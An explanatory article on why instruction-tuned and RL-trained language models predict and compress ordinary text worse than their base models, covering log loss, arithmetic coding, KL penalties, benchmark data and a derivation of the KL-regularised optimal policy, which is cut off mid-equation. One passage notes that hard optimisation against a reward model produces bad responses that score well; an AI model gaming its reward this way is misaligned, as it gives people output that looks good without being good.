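# Why instruction-tuned and RL-trained language models compress worse but perform better

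## What do log loss, compression and post-training mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict very large amounts of human-written text, much of it from the web, and the result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, answers questions and solves problems. Chatbots and coding agents run on post-trained models. However, a post-trained model usually predicts ordinary text less well than its base model did. It also compresses text less well, because good prediction and good compression are equivalent.

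Meta released Llama 2, a family of open models, in 2023 in a base version and a chat version. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured how well each version predicted BBC news stories published after Meta had built the models. The base version did better, both on the news stories and on the study's other eight collections of text, some of which were conversations with chat assistants, where one would expect a chat model to predict well.

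Now ask a question instead. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a later pair of models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on it. The base model's continuation names George W. Bush and then wanders through the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both outputs contain the right name, but only the second is what a person asking would want. (The first is no malfunction. A web page containing that fragment could easily go on like that.)

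### Log loss, perplexity and bits per character

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these add up to 1. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score text that already exists, the program runs the model along it and notes, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Log loss*, also called cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

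$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a phrase has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/100. With base-2 logarithms, their losses are 1, 2, 1 and 6.64 bits. The total is 10.64 bits, so the log loss is 2.66 bits per token. The improbable token contributes more than the other three together. Each halving of a token's probability adds one bit to its loss, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

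*Perplexity* is the exponential of log loss per token, so lower is better. In the example it is 2 to the power 2.66, or about 6.3, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over 6.3 tokens at every step.

Log loss per token and perplexity both depend on how the model splits text into tokens, which varies between model families. Suppose the four-token phrase is 20 characters long and a second model, whose tokenizer splits it into five tokens, also needs 10.64 bits in all. The second model's log loss is 2.13 bits per token and its perplexity is 4.4, although it has predicted the phrase no better. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses *bits per character*, the total bits divided by the number of characters, which is 0.53 for both models here. It also fixes the context at 1,900 tokens for every model, because text is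 easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available. A base model and its chat version normally share a tokenizer, so any of the three measures works for comparing them.

### How a probability becomes a code length

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any source of predictions into a lossless file compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that interval, the part from 0.09 to 0.36. It does the same for X and the last I. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies the small interval that remains, in this case the seven bits 0101010. The decoder runs the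 same model, divides the interval in the same way, and recovers each letter in turn by finding which part the number falls in.

Each token shrinks the interval by a factor equal to its probability, so the final width is the product of all the probabilities. Identifying an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits (*Ranking LLMs by compression*, 2024). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each token adds $-\log_2$ of its probability to the file's length, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 6.64 bits for 1/100. Rounding adds a bit or two in total, however long the message is. The file's length is otherwise the log loss in bits per token times the number of tokens, so a model with lower log loss on a text compresses it into a smaller file.

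Delétang and colleagues tried this on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia dump. The standard compressor gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to 8.3%. The language models processed only 2,048 bytes of text at a time, and gzip reduced the file only to 48.1% under the same limit. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models compress, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

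They also leave out the size of the model. Decoding the file requires the model, and Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the file is only one gigabyte. When Delétang and colleagues add the model to the total, Chinchilla's 8.3% becomes 14,008.3%, while gzip, a program of a few kilobytes, stays at 32.3%. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) writes the full description length of a data set as the complexity of the model plus the code length of the data given the model. The Hutter Prize, a standing contest to compress enwik9, counts both parts. Its page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes from September 2024, about 11% of the original.

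Language model researchers normally report only the second part. Huang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the parameters add a negligible amount to the total if one model compresses enough text. Alternatively, the sender can transmit only the untrained network and its training code, and the decoder can train the model on each piece of text as it recovers it, but this is very slow with large models. Leaving out the parameters hardly matters when comparing a base model with its chat version, because both have the same number of parameters and including them would add the same amount to each total.

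### What training can reduce and what it cannot

Even a perfect predictor has some log loss, because the next word is often uncertain. Suppose that at some point in news reports the next word is "said" 90% of the time and "told" 10% of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that assigns 50% to each word has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that assigns 99% to "said" and 1% to "told" correctly ranks "said" as more likely, but its average loss is still 0.68 bits, because it loses 6.64 bits each time the word is "told".

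The 0.47 bits are the *entropy* of the text: the shortest average code that anyone could achieve, even with the true probabilities in hand. Whatever a model pays beyond that is the *KL divergence* from the text to the model, the extra code length that comes from encoding samples of one distribution with a code built for another. Write $P$ for the true distribution of the text and $Q$ for the model's. Then

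$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log_2 Q(x)\right] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log_2 P(x)\right]}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}$ is the average over texts drawn from $P$. The two terms on the right add up to the left side because $\log_2 P(x)$ cancels. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. In the example it is 0.53 bits for the even-handed model and 0.21 for the overconfident one.

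Training changes $Q$ but not $P$, so it can reduce only the KL divergence. The exact entropy of English is unknown, but any predictor's log loss gives an upper bound on it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put the best compressors of the time at about 1.5 bits per character and people at about 1. (Chinchilla's 8.3% is 0.66 bits per byte, but on text full of markup.) When two models predict the same text with the same context, the entropy is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If a chat model's log loss on BBC stories is higher than its base model's, the whole gap is extra KL divergence, which means the chat model's probabilities are further from how the journalists write.

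### Proper scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a score. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. Log loss is strictly proper because, in the split above, the penalty for reporting $Q$ when the truth is $P$ is zero only when $Q = P$.

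Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and the chance of rain is 70%. An honest forecast of 70% averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Of the answers a calibrated model gives a 70% probability, 70% are right. Calibration is a weaker property than low log loss. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Bad calibration always increases log loss, though. If events a model gives a 70% probability happen half the time, changing those forecasts to 50% would lower the loss. A model can be well calibrated on individual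 tokens and badly calibrated on whole answers to questions, or the reverse.

### The training stages

Pretraining minimises log loss on documents, nearly all written by people. Every token contributes to the loss, whether it belongs to a proof or a cookie notice. Because log loss is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the documents, including their clutter.

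*Instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, written by people or, increasingly, generated by other models, and train the model to predict the response from the instruction. Lambert describes this stage as teaching format and preparing the model to follow instructions. The model still learns to imitate text from other sources one token at a time, but that text is much less varied than the web, and the loss no longer rewards predicting text such as news reports.

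Reinforcement learning changes the loss as well as the text. In *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices as a numerical score. The language model then generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. As Lambert stresses, the score belongs to the whole response, whereas instruction tuning corrects each token separately, and the model also gets negative feedback, examples of what to avoid. The training text is now the model's own output. How likely a person would have been to write a given response does not enter into the reward. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and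 can train on stored pairs of responses, which need not come from the model in training.)

*RLVR*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on generated code. It too trains the model on its own outputs, which often include a long *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. RLVR is the newest of these stages. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 introduced it to instruction-following models and DeepSeek R1 scaled it up for reasoning.

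A reward model only approximates what people want, so optimising hard enough against it will produce bad responses that score well. A common safeguard is the *KL penalty*. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and they subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The penalty is the number of extra bits needed to encode the new model's responses with a code built for the old one. A response that was very improbable under the old model therefore needs a high reward to outweigh the penalty. The developers choose how heavily to weigh the penalty against the reward. Log loss also contains a KL divergence, but the one in the penalty is measured from the new model to the old one, using text that the new model generates and no human documents.

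### The compression thesis

Some researchers hold that intelligence is the ability to predict and compress, or at least that it can be measured by that ability. Marcus Hutter, who funds the Hutter Prize, argues in the FAQ of its *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* that better compression provably means better prediction, and that predicting one's environment well is key to acting well in it. File size can therefore stand in for a concept that is otherwise hard to define. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of action, writing that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal definition sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighting each by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count more, as *Measuring Intelligence through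 Games* (2011) paraphrases it. The sum does not include log loss. Prediction matters as a means to reward, and Hutter's FAQ accordingly names two ingredients of intelligence, compression and the maximisation of utility. Legg and Hutter also record the objection that a powerful compressor might not easily turn into a general-purpose artificial intelligence. The best-known evidence for the thesis in language models is the close correlation that Huang and colleagues found between compression and benchmark scores. They tested only base models because, in their view, fine-tuned models "are no longer general-purpose compressors". If a chat model compresses text worse than its base model but does more of what people ask, it ranks below the base model when intelligence is measured by file size and above it when measured by goals achieved.

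## How much worse do post-trained models predict text?

### Llama 2 and OLMo

In 2024, Li and colleagues made the first systematic comparison and found that post-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text they tested. The base models came from two open families, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The post-trained models had all gone through RLHF: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 (which the Allen Institute built on Llama 2) and a version of OLMo. Three of the collections were typical pretraining material, namely Wikipedia, scientific papers, and C4, a large cleaned crawl of the web. Two others, BBC stories and a later batch of scientific papers, were newer than the models. One held instructions with responses, and three held conversations with chat assistants.

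The reward doesn't encourage a model to predict encyclopaedia articles, so the results on Wikipedia and the web are expected. The worse results on the instruction and chat collections are harder to explain, because those collections resemble the text used in post-training. Two things probably contribute. First, recorded conversations include the user's messages, but developers usually train a chat model to predict only the assistant's side. Second, the replies come from other models and human volunteers, while RLHF moves a model towards the replies its reward model scores highest, which may not be the ones another assistant would typically give.

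Li and colleagues trained every model further, base and post-trained alike, on each text collection and then measured perplexity on that collection again. The post-trained models still predicted the text worse, even when it was instructions or chat. If post-training had left the ability to predict ordinary text intact but unused, some further training on BBC stories, for example, should have closed the gap. Li and colleagues conclude only that the ability is not trivial to recover. Their experiment doesn't show how much more training a post-trained model would need to catch up.

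Overconfidence could also raise perplexity without any loss of knowledge, as with the model that gives "said" a probability of 99% when the true figure is 90%. To check, Li and colleagues used the *Shannon game*, which ignores the size of the probabilities and counts how many wrong tokens the model ranks above the right one. The test passages came from LAMBADA, a set of narratives in which the task is to predict the final word. The base version of Llama 2 7B ranked an average of 7.62 wrong tokens above the right one, and the chat version ranked 9.99. At 70B the averages were 6.18 and 8.64. The chat models are therefore worse at ranking the candidates, as well as at estimating their probabilities.

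The share of passages whose last word the model got exactly right fell less evenly, from 68.4% to 56.7% at 7B but only from 67.6% to 66.5% at 70B. The 70B chat model was right almost as often as its base model, but when it missed, the right word tended to rank lower. A few passages with very bad rankings can raise the average rank, and one set of stories is a narrow test. Still, the chat model did worse than its base model at both sizes, and overconfidence alone can't change the ranking.

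In the same study, post-trained models did have lower perplexity on their own output than base models had on theirs. On that text they gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. They did not concentrate probability this way on human text, where they gave slightly more of the vocabulary a non-negligible probability (above one in a hundred million) than the base models did. Li and colleagues suspect that concentrating probability this way helps a model plan long answers, but the perplexity results don't depend on that explanation.

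Li and colleagues tested only a few models, and they say they lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. The RLHF models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning before any preference training, so the gap between a base model and its RLHF version is the combined effect of at least two stages. The results don't show how much of that gap comes from reinforcement learning.

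### Newer models

For newer models, the most convenient figures come from research on *quantization*, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Researchers report the perplexity and benchmark scores of the original 16-bit model as a baseline for the quantized one. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports them for the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, the open models that Alibaba released in 2025. *Float8@2bits* (Putzky, Genzel and colleagues, 2026) covers several families, including both versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

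The table gives their perplexities at 16-bit precision on C4 and on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. The extra bits per token are the difference between the two models' log losses, which equals the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the post-trained model's perplexity to the base model's. The Qwen3 rows come from Zheng and colleagues and the Llama rows from Putzky and colleagues.

| Model | WikiText-2, base → post-trained | Extra bits per token | C4, base → post-trained | Extra bits per token |
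|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 12.7 → 20.9 | 0.72 | 17.1 → 25.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.39 → 16.7 | 0.83 | 13.4 → 19.2 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.90 → 13.7 | 0.79 | 11.6 → 16.6 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 → 6.76 | 0.21 | 8.43 → 9.75 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 → 3.59 | 0.44 | 5.82 → 6.74 | 0.21 |

Post-training made prediction worse in every pair, but by very different amounts. An arithmetic coder would need 2.55 bits per token to compress the Wikipedia articles with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.76 with the Instruct version, an increase of about 8%. With Qwen3 4B, it would need 2.98 bits with the base version and 3.78 with the post-trained one, an increase of about 27%.

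Comparing a post-trained model with a smaller base model also shows how large the loss is. The post-trained Qwen3 4B has a perplexity of 13.7 on WikiText-2, worse than the 0.6B base model's 12.7, and the two are nearly level on C4, a dataset of web text. On this measure, post-training undid the benefit of having more than six times as many parameters. Yet the post-trained 4B model correctly answered 69.7% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, while the 0.6B base model correctly answered 52.3%.

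Putzky and colleagues also tested larger post-trained Qwen3 models, but not their base versions. They used the same 2,048-token context as Zheng and colleagues, so their results can be roughly compared with that group's base-model results. WikiText-2 perplexity rises from 6.99 for the base model to 9.73 after post-training at 8B, and from 6.38 to 8.64 at 14B. The increases are 0.48 and 0.44 bits per token, noticeably smaller than in the smaller models. On C4 they are 0.35 and 0.31 bits. Larger models may lose less, but the two groups may also have sampled or prepared the text differently.

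The gap on both data sets is larger for Qwen3 8B than for Llama 3.1 8B, so model size can't be the whole reason why Qwen3 lost more than Llama 3.1. The two developers used different post-training data and methods, and Alibaba also trained Qwen3 to write long chains of thought. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

Putzky and colleagues' tables don't include base versions of the newest models they cover. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, from the Allen Institute's latest generation, has a perplexity of 6.95 on WikiText-2 and 11.52 on C4, but without its base model's figures we can't tell how much post-training raised perplexity.

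### Task scores beside log loss

Post-trained Qwen3 models do not always score better on benchmarks than their base models. Zheng and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy fell after post-training in all three Qwen3 pairs in the table: from 52.3% to 47.1% at 0.6B, from 61.0% to 60.0% at 1.7B, and from 73.0% to 69.7% at 4B. They also ran six easier tests of reasoning and common sense. At 4B, the post-trained model did better on two sets of school science questions and on yes-or-no questions about a passage. It did worse on the other three, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the real continuation of a short description.

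These tests are closely related to log loss because they are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, without the model writing anything. A chat model that has become worse at predicting human text will therefore tend to become worse at picking the continuation a human wrote. It also has no chance to reason before it answers, which is much of what recent post-training teaches.

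The benefits of post-training should show up when the model has to write a response, and Putzky and colleagues tested the post-trained models this way. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 84.7% of the problems using a chain of thought. It also succeeded on 73.6% of the prompts in IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions on things like length and format. But neither Putzky and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues ran the base models on these tests, so the two papers don't show how much post-training improved the scores alongside how much it worsened text prediction.

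Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the later Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from the same base model. The later model scored 50.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, up from 41.5%, and its IFEval score rose from 84.5% to 88.9%. GSM8K and MMLU scores fell by about a point or less. Perplexity on C4 rose from 6.74 to 6.87, an increase of less than 0.03 bits per token, whereas the original step from base to Instruct had added 0.21 bits. Large gains on some tasks can therefore come with almost no further loss in prediction. This suggests that the two don't change in a fixed ratio, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

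All of these figures come from open models. Developers of closed frontier models do not appear to publish text log loss for the models they release. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) did plot the pretrained model's final loss on a private collection of code, to show that it could be predicted from much smaller training runs, but it gave no matching figure after post-training. Outsiders can't easily measure the loss themselves, because they would need the probability of each token in a text they supply, and the public interfaces to closed models generally give probabilities, if at all, only for tokens that the model generates. People outside these companies therefore don't know how much worse the best current systems predict text than their own base models.

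### What can distort the comparison

Perplexities from model families with different tokenizers are not comparable. Putzky and colleagues report a C4 perplexity of 10.78 for Qwen3 32B and 9.75 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but this doesn't show that the smaller model predicts the web better. Comparisons within a row of the table avoid this problem. Comparing the Qwen3 and Llama rows is less exact because one family's tokens cover slightly more text than the other's. At roughly four characters per token, the table's losses range from about 0.05 to 0.2 bits per character.

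Context length matters too. Putzky and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a window of 4,096 tokens but Qwen3 only 2,048, which favours Llama. Differences in set-up can change perplexity nearly as much as post-training does. Zheng and colleagues quote a C4 perplexity of 9.2 for Llama 3 8B from their own earlier work, while Putzky and colleagues measured 8.43 for its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B. This gap is more than half the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. Some of it may reflect a real improvement in the model, but context length and the choice of C4 passages probably explain much of it. Comparisons between a base model and its chat version are most reliable when the same people measured both in the same way.

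A *chat template* is the format that wraps each conversation during post-training, with special markers for where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The standard way to measure perplexity is to run the model on plain text, such as a Wikipedia article, without the template. This input is normal for a base model, but a chat model rarely or never saw text in that form during post-training. The right prompt might recover some of the loss. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a carefully chosen prompt restored abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have erased. But if the missing template were the only problem, further training on plain text should fix the loss quickly, and the re-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that it doesn't.

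Memorised text is a more serious problem for WikiText-2, because its articles come from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses for pretraining. Llama 3.1 70B Base has a perplexity of 2.64 on it, or 1.4 bits per token. At four characters to a token, this is about 0.35 bits per character, roughly a third of the figure Legg and Hutter gave for people. The model is probably recalling some of these articles word for word. This may also explain why post-training worsens the 8B model's predictions equally on Wikipedia and C4, but worsens the 70B model's twice as much on Wikipedia as on C4. Wikipedia is where the 70B base model had the most recall to lose. If so, part of that 0.44 bits reflects weaker recall, which is little guide to how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

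Text written after training avoids this problem. In Li and colleagues' study, the post-trained models also did worse on the BBC stories and scientific papers written after their training, so memorisation can't account for the whole gap. However, those models date from 2023 and early 2024. The Zheng and Putzky studies used only the two older data sets, which had been public for years when Meta and Alibaba trained their models.

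Finally, the meaning of "base model" has changed somewhat since Llama 2. Many developers now use less ordinary web text and more mathematics, code and worked questions and answers towards the end of pretraining, so their base models have already moved away from typical web text before post-training starts. Qwen3 8B Base has a C4 perplexity of 10.4, worse than the 9.2 that Zheng and colleagues quote for Llama 3 8B, although Qwen3 is newer and has strong benchmark scores. This is only a hint, because the tokenizers differ. If part of the shift happens before pretraining officially ends, comparing the released base and chat versions understates the total decline in web-text prediction.

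### Which stage does the damage?

OpenAI ran into the problem with InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the recipe of supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but RLHF made it worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, among them reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Researchers call a loss of this kind an *alignment tax*. The remedy was to go on pretraining a little during reinforcement learning. Each update combined the usual RLHF objective with a term for ordinary text:

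$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen copy saved after supervised fine-tuning, $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $z$ is a passage of pretraining text. The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, is log loss on $z$ with the sign reversed, so it rewards the model for giving high probability to human documents.

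This mixture removed much of the tax, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the benchmarks. It also worked better than a stronger KL penalty, which covers only the model's own responses and so doesn't directly limit changes in how it predicts other text, such as a news story or a web page. Ouyang and colleagues judged the result by benchmark scores, however, so their evidence about the tax concerns accuracy rather than log loss, even though log loss was part of the training objective.

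More recently, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning directly in *RL's Razor*. For each of three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use), they trained some copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B by supervised fine-tuning and others by RLVR, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a set of programming problems. Because the amount of forgetting depends on a method's settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new skill and old benchmark scores. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly moved as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with a substantial drop in the old scores, and the contrast was sharpest in mathematics.

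Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting whichever training method caused it. In their formula, this divergence is the extra code length needed to encode the starting model's responses with a code built for the trained model. A curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy problem with a small image classifier. The size of the change in the model's parameters did not predict forgetting consistently.

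The toy problem also let Shenfeld and colleagues test whether reinforcement learning is inherently better at preserving knowledge. The network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many correct ways to label the images. When they used the correct labelling closest to the starting network in KL divergence for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training data moves the model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually moves it less because it trains on the model's own outputs, to which the model already assigned reasonably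 high probability, whereas a supervised data set may contain answers the model would hardly ever have given.

Chen and colleagues found the same ordering in separate experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70B model raised puzzle accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. When they trained the same model to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning produced a larger gain than reinforcement learning (25.2 points compared with 18.4), but it also lowered scores on other tasks more (27.8 points compared with 3.4).

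They also tested which part of reinforcement learning limits forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm taught the models less but caused about as little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. To limit forgetting, the training data apparently has to come from a recent version of the model.

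Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning, although the usual intuition predicts the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model, which penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the target produces. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises the model for producing what the target would not. The first is usually thought to spread probability widely and the second to concentrate it, which should make reinforcement learning forget more. The simulation represented the old knowledge and the new task as bell curves. When the model was a single curve, reinforcement learning did forget more. Gaining 0.9 of overlap with the new task reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.70, compared with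 0.64 under the supervised objective. When the model had two curves, one of them already over the old knowledge, reinforcement learning forgot less. It mostly moved the spare curve onto the new task, while the supervised objective drew probability away from the old curve and reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. A language model that has learned from billions of documents presumably resembles the second case more than the first, although this is only an analogy.

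*RL's Razor* links KL divergence to forgetting, but Chen and colleagues report that this relationship does not always hold in their experiments, so it is better read as a tendency than as a law.

The two papers make it plausible that instruction tuning causes most of the rise in log loss and that reinforcement learning adds little, but they do not establish it. Both start from models that had already been through a full round of post-training, so neither measures the change from a base model to its first chat version. Their reinforcement learning runs are also fairly short and use narrow tasks with checkable answers, whereas the alignment tax in InstructGPT appeared under RLHF, with a learned reward model and a broad range of prompts.

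Most importantly, both papers measure forgetting by benchmark accuracy, and neither reports log loss on ordinary text. Accuracy can barely change while log loss rises substantially. Of the three Qwen3 pairs in the table, whose figures come from Zheng and colleagues, the 1.7B model had the smallest drop in MMLU accuracy, one percentage point, and the largest increase in log loss on WikiText-2, 0.83 bits per token.

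## Why does training for reward raise log loss?

Part of the rise in log loss follows from the objective that reinforcement learning optimises. If that objective is a reward minus a KL penalty, as in RLHF, a short derivation gives a formula for the optimal model. We can use it to calculate how that model's log loss differs from the starting model's on any source of text. For simplicity, we assume that reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, as it does in some reasoning projects. More often, as Lambert notes, the penalty is measured against a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model. The same algebra then applies with that model in place of the base model, but the result excludes any change in log loss from instruction tuning.

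### The best model under a KL penalty

Take one prompt and consider every response $y$ that a model could give to it. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the base model's probability of that response, $r(y)$ for its reward and $b$ for the weight of the KL penalty. Training looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

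Lambert solves this by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r$ equals $b\log e^{r/b}$, the expression in the last bracket is $-b$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y)$ divided by $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/b}$. That denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/b}$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad J(\pi)=b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

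$Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the score is highest when the KL divergence is zero. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, with a score of $b\log Z$.

Multiplying each response's probability under the base model by $e^{r/b}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives $\pi^*$. Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, and a response that the base model could never produce still has a probability of zero. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes. As the penalty grows without limit, $\pi^*$ approaches the base model, and as the penalty shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches reward maximisation among the responses the base model can give.

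For example, suppose there are three possible responses, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and $b$ is 0.5. The factor for the second response is $e^2$, or 7.39, so $Z$ is 0.5 + 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.2 = 2.92. The new probabilities are about 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. Mean reward rises from 0.30 to 0.76, and after the penalty the model scores 0.54. A model that always gave the second response would earn the full reward of 1 but score only 0.40, because the penalty would be 0.60.

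Physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the same result through control theory and reinforcement learning and concludes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the result also holds for tasks with many steps, where an agent's whole trajectory receives a single reward.

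### The change in log loss

Now let $p$ be any source of responses to the same prompt, such as people, another chatbot or the base model. The log loss of $\pi^*$ on this source is the average of $-\log\pi^*(y)$, and the formula for $\pi^*$ splits this into the base model's loss and two other terms. Subtracting the base model's loss leaves

$$\text{change in log loss}=\log Z-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]}{b}$$

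This is a special case of an identity Dymetman proves for a much wider family of distributions. The new model's code for a response is longer than the old model's by $\log Z$ minus an amount proportional to the response's reward. Whether the new model compresses a source better or worse than the old one therefore depends only on the source's average reward.

When the source is the base model itself, the change can't be negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

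$$\log Z=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(y)/b}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{r(y)}{b}\right]$$

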